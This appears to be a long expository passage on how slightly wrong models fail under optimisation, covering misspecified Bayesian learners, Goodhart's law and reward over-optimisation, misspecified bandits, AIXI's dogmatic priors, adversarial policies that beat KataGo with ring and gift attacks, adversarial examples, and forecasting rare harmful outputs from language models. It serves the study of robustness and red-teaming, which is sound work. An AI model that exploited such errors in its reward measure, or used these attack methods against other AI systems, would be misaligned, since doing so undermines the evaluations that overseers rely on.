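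Miller and Dunson prove that with unlimited data, a change in the data's distribution changes the coarsened posterior only slightly if the change is small by the chosen measure of closeness. The choice of measure therefore matters. In the example with the tiny gap, if the learner judged each hypothesis by how likely it was to produce a measurement within 0.05 of the one observed, the gap would make almost no difference. The shortcut would not help, because with a single data point the power is almost exactly 1.

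Total variation distance is a more natural measure than relative entropy for rare exceptions that follow no rule. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If 1 per cent of the data are arbitrary, they move the distribution by at most 0.01 in total variation, but the relative entropy can be infinite if a hypothesis gives those data zero probability. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) develops a method that fits a model to reweighted data. For large samples, the method approximately finds the hypothesis that coarsening with total variation would favour most.

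### What keeps an error in one place

An error stays local if the learner has separate beliefs about the exceptional cases and the ordinary ones. Suppose *a* describes the ordinary cases and *b* the exceptional ones, the prior treats them as independent, and each part of the data depends on only one of them. The posterior then splits into two factors:

$$w(a,b\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\big[w(a)\,L_1(a)\big]\,\big[w(b)\,L_2(b)\big]$$

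However badly the learner describes the exceptional cases, its beliefs about *a* are the same as if it had never seen them.

The waterworks learner lacked this separation. Each of its hypotheses tied a claim about demand to a claim about bursts, so evidence about demand on ordinary days decided what it believed about bursts. If it had weighed the two claims independently, it would have learned both the 60 per cent and the 0.1 per cent. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the link came from assuming that noise was equal everywhere. An ordinary Bayesian learner performed very well when they trained it only on the points where its model was correct.

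Correlated inputs can also spread an error. Miller and Dunson simulated an output that followed a very slight curve in one input, while the learner assumed a straight line. Four other inputs had no effect but were strongly correlated with the first. With 10,000 data points, ordinary updating gave two of the irrelevant inputs effects clearly different from zero, because they helped to fit the curve. The 95 per cent intervals from the coarsened posterior contained the true effect of every input, though some were wider than necessary.

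Separation requires the learner to know which cases are exceptional, much as the theorem on selected bits requires a program that marks those bits in advance. It also helps if every average of the hypotheses' distributions is itself in the hypothesis class. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that the harmful kind of hypercompression cannot occur under that condition. Solomonoff's class has a similar property, since a program can average the forecasts of any two computable hypotheses at every step. But Grünwald and van Ommen's argument concerns independent data points, so it does not settle whether harmful hypercompression can occur for sequences in general.

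A learner whose actions affect its data may not settle on one hypothesis, even if it reliably finds the closest one. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the posterior then follows whichever hypotheses fit best given the mix of actions so far. At the waterworks, hypothesis A is closest only while bursts are rare, so if the learner's decisions caused a burst on more than about one day in 220, the evidence would start to favour hypothesis B.

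## Why can planning turn a rare error into a frequent one?

Unlike a forecaster, an agent that plans has some control over how often it meets exceptions. It uses its model to compare policies and follows the one with the highest predicted reward. If the model predicts too much reward in one situation, the policies that lead there score too highly, and the agent may choose one of them. An error about one situation in a thousand can then affect everything the agent does.

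### The reach-probability inequality

Let μ be the true environment and μ̂ the agent's model of it. Suppose they assign the same probabilities to the next observation and reward everywhere outside an exception region, and that the agent's total reward always lies within a range of width *R*. For a policy π, let *V*(π) be its expected total reward under μ, *V̂*(π) its expected total reward under μ̂, and *p*(π) its reach probability.

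Imagine running π in both environments at once, using the same random numbers for both. Until the agent first enters the exception region, both environments return the same observations, so the policy takes the same actions and the two histories are identical. The agent therefore enters the region in both runs or in neither. If it never enters, the total rewards are equal. If it does, they differ by at most *R*. Averaging over all runs gives

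$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)|\;\le\;R\,p(\pi)$$

The bound allows for the full difference *R* even if the agent leaves the region one step later, because a single visit can change what happens to the agent from then on.

Reinforcement learning theorists use similar results. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) bounds the difference between a policy's values in two environments by the distance between the distributions of histories the policy produces in each. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the chance of visiting unknown states the escape probability, and notes that when a policy's escape probability is small, the model must be similar to the true environment for that policy.

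The inequality concerns one fixed policy, but a planner chooses its policy by consulting the model. Let π̂ be the policy that is best in the model and π\* the one that is truly best. The planner's regret is the reward it loses by following π̂ instead of π\*, which we can split into three differences:

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

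The middle difference is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The inequality limits the other two, so

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;R\,\big[p(\pi^*)+p(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The planner can lose reward by entering the region and finding it worse than expected, or by staying away from something valuable there. If neither the planner's policy nor the optimal policy enters the region, the planner loses nothing, however wrong its model of the region is. *MOReL* (2020), a method for planning from recorded data, uses a deliberately pessimistic model of unknown states. MOReL's guarantee depends on how soon the optimal policy would reach those states.

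Neither inequality makes the reach probability small, and the limit on regret depends on a policy that the planner chooses using the flawed model.

### A thousand doors

Suppose an agent has to open one of 1,000 doors. Its model correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 for 999 of them. It predicts a reward of 1 for the last door, but the actual reward is −100.

An agent that picks a door at random opens the bad door with probability 0.001. The model's error about that door is 101, so its prediction of this agent's average reward is off by 0.101. The agent still earns about 0.40 on average. An agent that maximises predicted reward opens the bad door every time, so the prediction is off by the full 101. This agent's regret is 100.5, just under the limit of 101.

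The model is exactly right for 99.9 per cent of the doors. A tester who checked 100 doors chosen at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no error.

The change from harmless to disastrous happens gradually as the agent optimises harder. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study agents that maximise reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Developers use objectives of this kind in the later training of language models. If the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy in the model chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

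$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\eta\,\hat r(a)}$$

where π_ref is the reference policy, *r̂*(*a*) is the predicted reward and η sets how much the agent favours high predictions. For the doors, with random choice as the reference policy, this gives:

| η | Chance of opening the bad door | Predicted reward | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.51 | −0.71 |
| 10 | 12.9% | 0.56 | −12.5 |
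| 20 | 95.7% | 0.98 | −95.6 |
| no limit | 100% | 1.00 | −100 |

As η rises, the predicted reward increases while the true reward falls, so a designer who watched only the predictions would think the system was steadily improving.

Planning over many steps makes this worse, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. An agent that makes 30 choices in a row between left and right has about a billion plans to compare. Even if the model overrates only one of them, an exact planner will find it.

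### The optimiser's curse and extremal Goodhart

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to overestimate its payoff, even when no single error is large. Suppose all 1,000 doors pay exactly 0.5, and the agent's estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 1,000 is about 0.32 too high on average, because the agent has selected the door it overestimates most. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

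This effect is closely related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind the law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting for a high measure also selects for error. According to *Embedded Agency*, this is the easiest kind to deal with because a Bayesian agent can correct for it. For example, if the true values vary as much as the errors do, the agent should move each estimate halfway towards the average. The corrected estimate is then right on average, even for the option the agent selects.

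This correction works only if the agent's prior describes the errors accurately. In the example with one bad door, moving every estimate halfway towards the average still leaves the bad door with the highest estimate. That case is closer to extremal Goodhart, where optimisation pushes the agent outside the range in which the measure and the goal are correlated. The estimates of 0.5 are all reliable, but the only estimate of 1 is badly wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a model that learns from its training data that longer answers are better, and keeps preferring them after extra length stops helping.

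The harm from selection depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a door's estimate is the sum of its true value and an error, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A door with an estimate of 10 then has a true value of 5 on average, so choosing it is still a good idea. Only about one door in a trillion has an estimate of 10 or more. Now suppose that one door in a million also has an error of about 10 for some unrelated reason. Nearly all doors with an estimate around 10 now have this added error, and their true value is only about average.

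El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove a general version of this result. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the measure too hard is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Which one applies depends on how quickly large discrepancies between the measure and the goal become rare (the tail of the discrepancy). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the earlier assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when large values of both the discrepancy and the goal are very rare. They also give an example in which large discrepancies are more common and over-optimisation occurs.

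An exception region that is rare but contains very large errors produces the dangerous kind of tail in the distribution of errors. Making the region ten times rarer makes a random chooser ten times less likely to pick from it, but doesn't help an exact maximiser at all unless the region disappears from the available options.

### Errors that a planner avoids or survives

Planning can also make a rare error rarer. If the model predicted a reward of 0.2 for the bad door instead of 1, a maximiser would never open it. The prediction would still be off by 100.2, but the error would not reduce the maximiser's reward. A random chooser would still open the door once in a thousand choices.

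An error that makes a good option look unattractive causes regret. Suppose the last door gives a reward of 100 but the model predicts 0.2. The maximiser opens an ordinary door and receives 0.5, which is 99.5 less than the last door would have given. Since the model predicted that 0.5 correctly, the maximiser observes nothing that reveals the mistake.

In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) show that learning from experience doesn't always correct such errors. In a bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with uncertain rewards. Its regret is the total expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. A linear bandit algorithm assumes that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of some known features of the arm, so it can judge arms that it has hardly tried. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any algorithm with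 the best possible regret when this assumption holds will, in some problem where just one arm violates it, have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Its average loss per round therefore never shrinks.

The proof starts with a problem where the assumption holds. Over a million rounds with about a thousand arms, a good algorithm can pull inferior arms only a few thousand times in total, so it pulls at least one of them only a handful of times. The second problem is the same except that this arm's reward is raised until it is the best. Because the algorithm rarely pulls the arm, it observes much the same rewards as before, and there is a substantial chance that it will continue to pull the arm rarely.

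An algorithm that ignores the features and learns about each arm separately avoids this failure, but it learns more slowly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its regret after *T* rounds with *N* arms is √(*NT*), compared with *d*√*T* for a linear algorithm with *d* features. With 100,000 arms, 10 features and a million rounds, the regrets are about 316,000 and 10,000. Ghosh and colleagues propose testing whether the rewards are linear on a small sample of arms before choosing an algorithm. This works when many arms violate the assumption, but if only one in 100,000 does, the sample will almost certainly miss it.

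An overrated option is easier to correct, because the agent tries it and sees the result. If the agent with the bad door plays a million times and remembers what happened, it opens that door only once, so the loss of 100.5 averages about 0.0001 per round.

The Rmax algorithm relies on this kind of correction. As Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, Rmax treats a combination of state and action as unknown until it has tried it often enough, and assumes that unknown combinations give the maximum reward. When it follows the best plan in this optimistic model, it either gets nearly the best possible reward or tries an unknown combination and learns from it. If it needs *m* tries for each combination of *S* states and *A* actions, it can make at most *mSA* tries of unknown combinations. With 100 states, 10 actions and 50 tries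 each, that is 50,000 tries, after which every combination is known.

This guarantee holds only if the agent survives its mistakes and can lower its estimate for one door without changing the others, which a misspecified learner may be unable to do. A maximiser also makes its mistakes early. If 10 of the 1,000 doors are overrated and each causes a loss of 100, it opens all ten in its first ten rounds, while a random chooser opens one about every hundred rounds. If a single mistake is fatal, the maximiser fails in the first round.

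### Disasters that exist only in the agent's beliefs

Planning can go wrong even when the true environment is in the hypothesis class. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any computable policy they choose, as long as AIXI expects more than a small amount of reward from that policy.

Let ξ be an ordinary AIXI mixture and π the chosen policy. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but pays zero for ever once the agent departs from it. They then form a new mixture:

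$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This prior still gives every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight. But ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent sees while it follows π, so its observations never change their relative weights. The weight on ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 per cent if ε = 0.01.

Suppose total future reward lies between 0 and 1. If the agent departs from π, its expected reward is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so overall it expects at most ε/(1 + ε). If ξ predicts a reward of more than ε for continuing with π, continuing is better. With ε = 0.01, an agent that earns 2 per cent of the maximum by following π would follow it for ever, even in a world where any other action earns the full amount.

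Such an agent may predict its own rewards perfectly. Its model is wrong only about what happens after it leaves the routine, so its reach probability is zero. But the truly best policy does leave the routine and has a reach probability of 1, so the inequality allows the agent to lose almost everything.

Changing a Solomonoff predictor's universal computer changes the number of errors it makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that no similar guarantee can hold for AIXI in general.

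Dogmatic priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter admit that another of their examples, the indifference prior, is too. It uses a universal computer that reads the first *m* bits of a program as a random code for scrambling the agent's first *m* actions. Averaged over all the codes, those actions have no effect on what the agent expects to see, so an agent that lives for *m* steps regards all policies as equally good. This computer is unnatural because all its programs are more than *m* bits long. But ruling out bad priors would require a principled way to choose the universal computer, and Leike and Hutter see none in sight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic result to classes that do not contain the mixture itself. For each environment in the class, its prior gives much more weight to a copy that punishes any departure from π than to the original.

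Exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred would come from the part of the mixture without the threat. The agent might then depart from its routine, receive a reward and learn that the threat was false. But exploration is safe only if the threat is false. The robot that might drop an anvil on its own computer has the opposite problem. Its prior gives too little weight to a real disaster, and exploring could destroy it.

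### When the model is slightly wrong everywhere

Some models have no distinct exception region because they are slightly wrong in every situation. For a fixed policy, these errors add up fairly slowly. Suppose that at each of *H* steps, the model's distribution for the next observation and reward is within α of the true one in total variation. We can then run the policy in the model and the true environment, with the random numbers chosen so that the probability of the histories first differing at any given step is at most α. The predicted value is therefore off by at most *RH*α, which is a thousandth of the range over 1,000 steps if α is one in a million. If the model also has an exception region, we add *R* times the probability that the policy reaches it to this bound.

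Errors in the estimated values of states can matter more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a bound that Singh and Yee proved in 1994. Suppose every state's estimated value is within ε of its value under the best policy, and the agent always takes the action that looks best. It then loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198. The survey calls this pessimistic but finite. If values lie between 0 and 1, however, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 1.98, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. To guarantee a loss below 0.1, the estimates would have to be accurate to about 0.0005.

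This bound applies to an agent that already has good estimates. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) studies how hard it is to learn such estimates. In its setting, each situation has *d* features, and for every policy some weighted sum of the features predicts future reward to within δ. The agent has to find a good policy by trial and error.

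Du and colleagues' difficult example is a tree with *H* levels, in which the agent repeatedly goes left or right. One end point, the winner, gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. Each point in the tree has a random direction in a *d*-dimensional space as its features. When *d* is large enough, random directions are nearly at right angles to each other. Using the winner's features as weights therefore gives a weighted sum of about 1 at the winner and within δ of 0 at the other points, so the features meet the requirement. But they don't help the agent find the winner, because a reward of 0 at a losing end point fits the approximate model equally well whichever of the remaining end points is the winner.

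The agent therefore has to try an exponential number of paths once δ exceeds roughly √(*H*/*d*), even if it already knows everything about the tree except the rewards. If the features predicted the best policy's rewards exactly, a polynomial number would be enough in a deterministic world like this one. Learning is also much easier if the agent can watch an expert whose policy follows a simple rule in the features. Some kinds of small error don't cause this difficulty. Du and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist when the model's transition probabilities are accurate in total variation, which is stricter than requiring a small error in each probability separately.

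Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, reduced the problem to a single choice among many actions. By their formula, in some problems with a billion actions, about 17,000 features and an error of 0.1, a learner must try half a billion actions on average to find the one that has a reward of 1. With exact features and no noise, a learner could work out every action's reward by trying 17,000 well-chosen actions.

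They also show that the learner can test far fewer actions if it accepts a larger loss. If the error is at most ε, it can find an action within about 2ε(1 + √(2*d*)) of the best, and the number of actions it must test grows only slightly faster than *d*. With 100 features and an error of 0.001, testing about 630 actions is enough to get within about 0.03 of the best, even among a billion. The learner tests actions whose features are well spread out and fits the weights by least squares. The factor of √*d* arises because small errors in the measurements can add up, instead of cancelling, in the estimate for an untested action.

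In ordinary prediction, if the test cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, the average squared error approaches a level of order ε², whatever the number of features. A maximiser's result depends on the largest error among all the actions it could take, which can be large even when the average error is small. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) notes that the best efficient algorithms for the general problem still had an error of order ε√*d*, which can be considerable when there are many features.

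In repeated problems, the loss does not go away with experience. Over *n* rounds, the regret bound of Lattimore and colleagues includes a term of order ε*n*√*d*, ignoring logarithms, so the average loss per round need not fall below about ε√*d*. For planning over many steps, their bound on the loss is of order ε√*d*/(1 − γ)². With the same 100 features, an error of 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is about 100, which is all the reward available if each step gives at most 1. For problems where outside events drive the uncertainty, *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) finds a similar term that grows with the number of episodes and describes it as unavoidable in general.

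Hong and colleagues extend guarantees of this kind to agents that pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy. They measure misspecification as the largest error that the best hypothesis in the class makes over all situations and actions. If the model of the 1,000 doors were the agent's only hypothesis, this measure would be 101, even though the model is exact for 999 doors. A guarantee that depends on the largest error is therefore of little use against rare, large exceptions. Their main results also require the designer to know in advance how large the misspecification is, and the result for problems with many steps assumes that the algorithm's estimates of its own uncertainty are valid.

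Hong and colleagues contrast their condition with a local one, used by Li and Yang (2024), that limits the error only in situations that the relevant policies visit. The local condition is closer to the reach-probability inequality, because errors in situations that no relevant policy visits do not count. But a designer who relies on it has to know which policies are relevant, and an overrated situation can make a policy relevant that nobody would otherwise have considered.

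## Do trained systems that are right almost everywhere fail this way?

In the example with 1,000 doors, the agent's search for reward led it to the one door its model was wrong about. An opponent can also search for such errors. The board game Go is the clearest test, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. Even so, researchers have trained weak players that beat a superhuman program in most games by steering it into a kind of position it badly misjudges.

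### Weak players that beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The network learned mainly from games KataGo played against itself. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures the amount of search.

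Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary started by playing randomly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When looking ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could run that network on any position but had no access to the numbers inside it. As the adversary improved, the researchers moved it from early versions of KataGo to stronger ones that used more search.

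The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, by passing when the scoring rules for computer Go put the adversary ahead. Trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that used no search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

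Training a new adversary against the repaired program exposed a weakness that was much harder to fix. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often changes only one move before the capture. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

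The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Three defences

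In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the same trick.

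Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against later versions of this defence and tried two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second was a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. They therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly.

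| Program attacked | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more positions | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | ring, from a new adversary | 512 | 81% |
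| The same | ring, from the same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker wins much less often when the defender searches more. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27 per cent at 65,536. However much the defender searches, it still uses the same network to score the positions it reaches. All the convolutional networks in the table played at a superhuman level, which Tseng and colleagues think begins at about 64 visits. The vision transformer needs far more search, and they estimate that it plays like a top human at 32,768 visits.

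In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this. All the other successful attacks in the table use rings, with differences in shape that hardly matter to a human defender. The networks had been trained on many examples of rings by then but still had not learned to defend against them, which Tseng and colleagues say amateurs learn easily.

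The defences did increase the computing power needed for an attack. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, so defending against a fixed attack takes fairly little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might give full protection, if the attacks could be generated with less computing power. Yet training the new adversary in the table took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

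*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the two types of network and tests the result in 720 games that begin with a ring already on the board. It reports that the combined network handles these patterns better. However, Tseng and colleagues describe an earlier network of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable.

There seem to be no later published tests of attack and defence in Go, so it is uncertain how well the current KataGo would resist a new adversary. Two news reports give indirect evidence. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July with a two-stone head start, but said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently. That match tested ordinary playing strength. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the Chinese champion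 Ke Jie claimed on a livestream in August that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving them nine stones. His claim is consistent with the earlier experiments but is only anecdotal.

### Why KataGo's strength hid the weakness

A Go program's rating comes from its results against opponents who are trying to play well. Such opponents rarely build the positions that KataGo misjudges, because the ring strategy loses to a competent player. If one ordinary game in a million contained a decisive ring, losing every such game would barely lower a program's rating. But an opponent who aims for a decisive ring can produce one in nearly every game.

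KataGo's policy is the same in both cases, but it is more likely to reach the dangerous positions because its opponent, which is part of its environment, has changed. Its planning does not help it avoid these positions, because its network rates them as winning.

Many amateurs and professionals had also played against KataGo or used it to analyse games since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. The weakness their ring adversary used was easy to exploit once found, but finding it took a deliberate search and a fair amount of computation. Training the adversary took about 2,200 days on a single high-end graphics processor (or the equivalent on several), roughly 14 per cent of what KataGo's own training had taken.

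Self-play can miss this weakness, even though each player trains against an opponent that is trying to win, because both players share the same network. If the network wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither player has a reason to attack one, so the training games contain few examples that would correct the mistake. Tseng and colleagues consider this a likely cause because changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would remove it.

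Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) finds similar weaknesses in TiZero, a strong program for simulated football. The paper's method varies the starting situation, such as the position of the ball, and keeps those where TiZero does worst relative to a set of other programs. In a range of these situations, weaker programs did better than TiZero.

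### Errors that are close to every typical input

A Go attacker needs many moves to reach a ring position, but image classifiers often fail much closer to ordinary inputs. A change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied whether the geometry of high-dimensional spaces could explain why such errors are both rare and close to ordinary inputs.

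Gilmer and colleagues used an artificial task where they knew the right answer for every input. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space, and it lies on one of two spheres with the same centre. The inner sphere has a radius of 1 and the outer one a radius of 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. They trained a neural network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points.

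They then started from random points and moved each one along its sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's loss. This search found errors on the spheres themselves. The average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error they could find was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Suppose all the errors on the inner sphere form a cap around one pole. In three dimensions, a cap that covers 1 per cent of the sphere's surface is a small patch, and a random point is on average more than one radius away from it. In *n* dimensions, a random point's height above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, because the squares of its *n* coordinates add up to 1. For *n* = 500 this is 0.045, so nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator. A cap that covers 1 per cent of the surface begins 2.33 standard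 deviations up, at a height of only 0.10.

A cap is the arrangement that keeps a given share of errors as far as possible from a typical point. Any other arrangement brings them closer on average. If μ is the share of the sphere that a classifier gets wrong, the average distance *d* to the nearest error is therefore at most about

$$d\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.23 for one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance. The bound holds for any classifier, and when Gilmer and colleagues trained three types of network on different amounts of data, the distances they measured were close to it.

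Random noise would hardly ever reveal these errors. A random step of length 0.18 from a typical point changes its height by only about 0.008, because the step spreads over 500 directions. Someone who knows which way the pole lies can aim the same step at it and raise the height by about 0.18.

One of the networks was simple enough to inspect. It rotates the input to get coordinates *z*ᵢ, then classifies the input as on the outer sphere if the sum of αᵢ*z*ᵢ² exceeds 1. It makes no errors if all 500 learned numbers αᵢ lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, well over half of the αᵢ were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was at most about one in 100 billion. The deviations cancel out for a typical point, but an attacker can move the point in a direction where they don't.

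With unlimited training data, this network learned all 500 numbers correctly. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a solution that made no errors and trained it on a million points, its average loss improved while its worst errors came back within 1,000 steps. The training rewarded confident answers on typical points and gave almost no weight to rare points.

### How far the geometry carries over to real data

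The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and it weakens as errors become rarer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that separates the two spheres with almost no errors, even under attack, using a modest amount of training data. High dimension therefore does not make the task impossible.

Real data also do not spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary trained network got 0.7 per cent of the images wrong, and the nearest error was 1.3 away on average. Its errors were about five times closer than the geometry required, so something about the network or its training must explain much of the weakness. Designers could therefore make the network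 more robust without first making it more accurate, and they have done so by training on adversarial examples.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar bound for the sphere, then extends the approach to images whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that each class of images fills enough of the space, and real photographs may fill very little of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the sphere result a warning about geometry and doubts that it explains practical adversarial examples by itself. I agree. The result proves that a system with a tiny error rate can still make errors next to almost every input, but developers have to test whether their particular system does.

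### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A developer may want to know how often errors will occur when nobody is deliberately looking for them. Tests of language models usually involve hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate from a small test what a much larger number of queries would produce.

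A language model can give different answers to the same query, so each query has some probability *p* of producing a given bad behaviour. A model that behaves well in every test may still have a *p* of one in a million on some query and one in a thousand on another. Jones and colleagues estimate *p* for each test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer. They study how the highest values of *p* grow with the number of queries.

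They convert each probability to a score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Results from extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or very small observations, suggest that for high scores the share *S*(ψ) of queries that score above ψ often follows

$$\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The method estimates *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. It forecasts the worst of *n* queries by finding the score at which *S* is 1/*n* and converting that score back into a probability. So −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

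For example, suppose the worst query in a hundred has a *p* of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand has one in 10,000. Then −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 has a *p* of about 0.2 per cent and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent. A developer who tested only a thousand queries, with one answer each, would probably see nothing wrong.

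Many small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63 per cent. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using versions of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, this fell to 72 per cent. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method produced them 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

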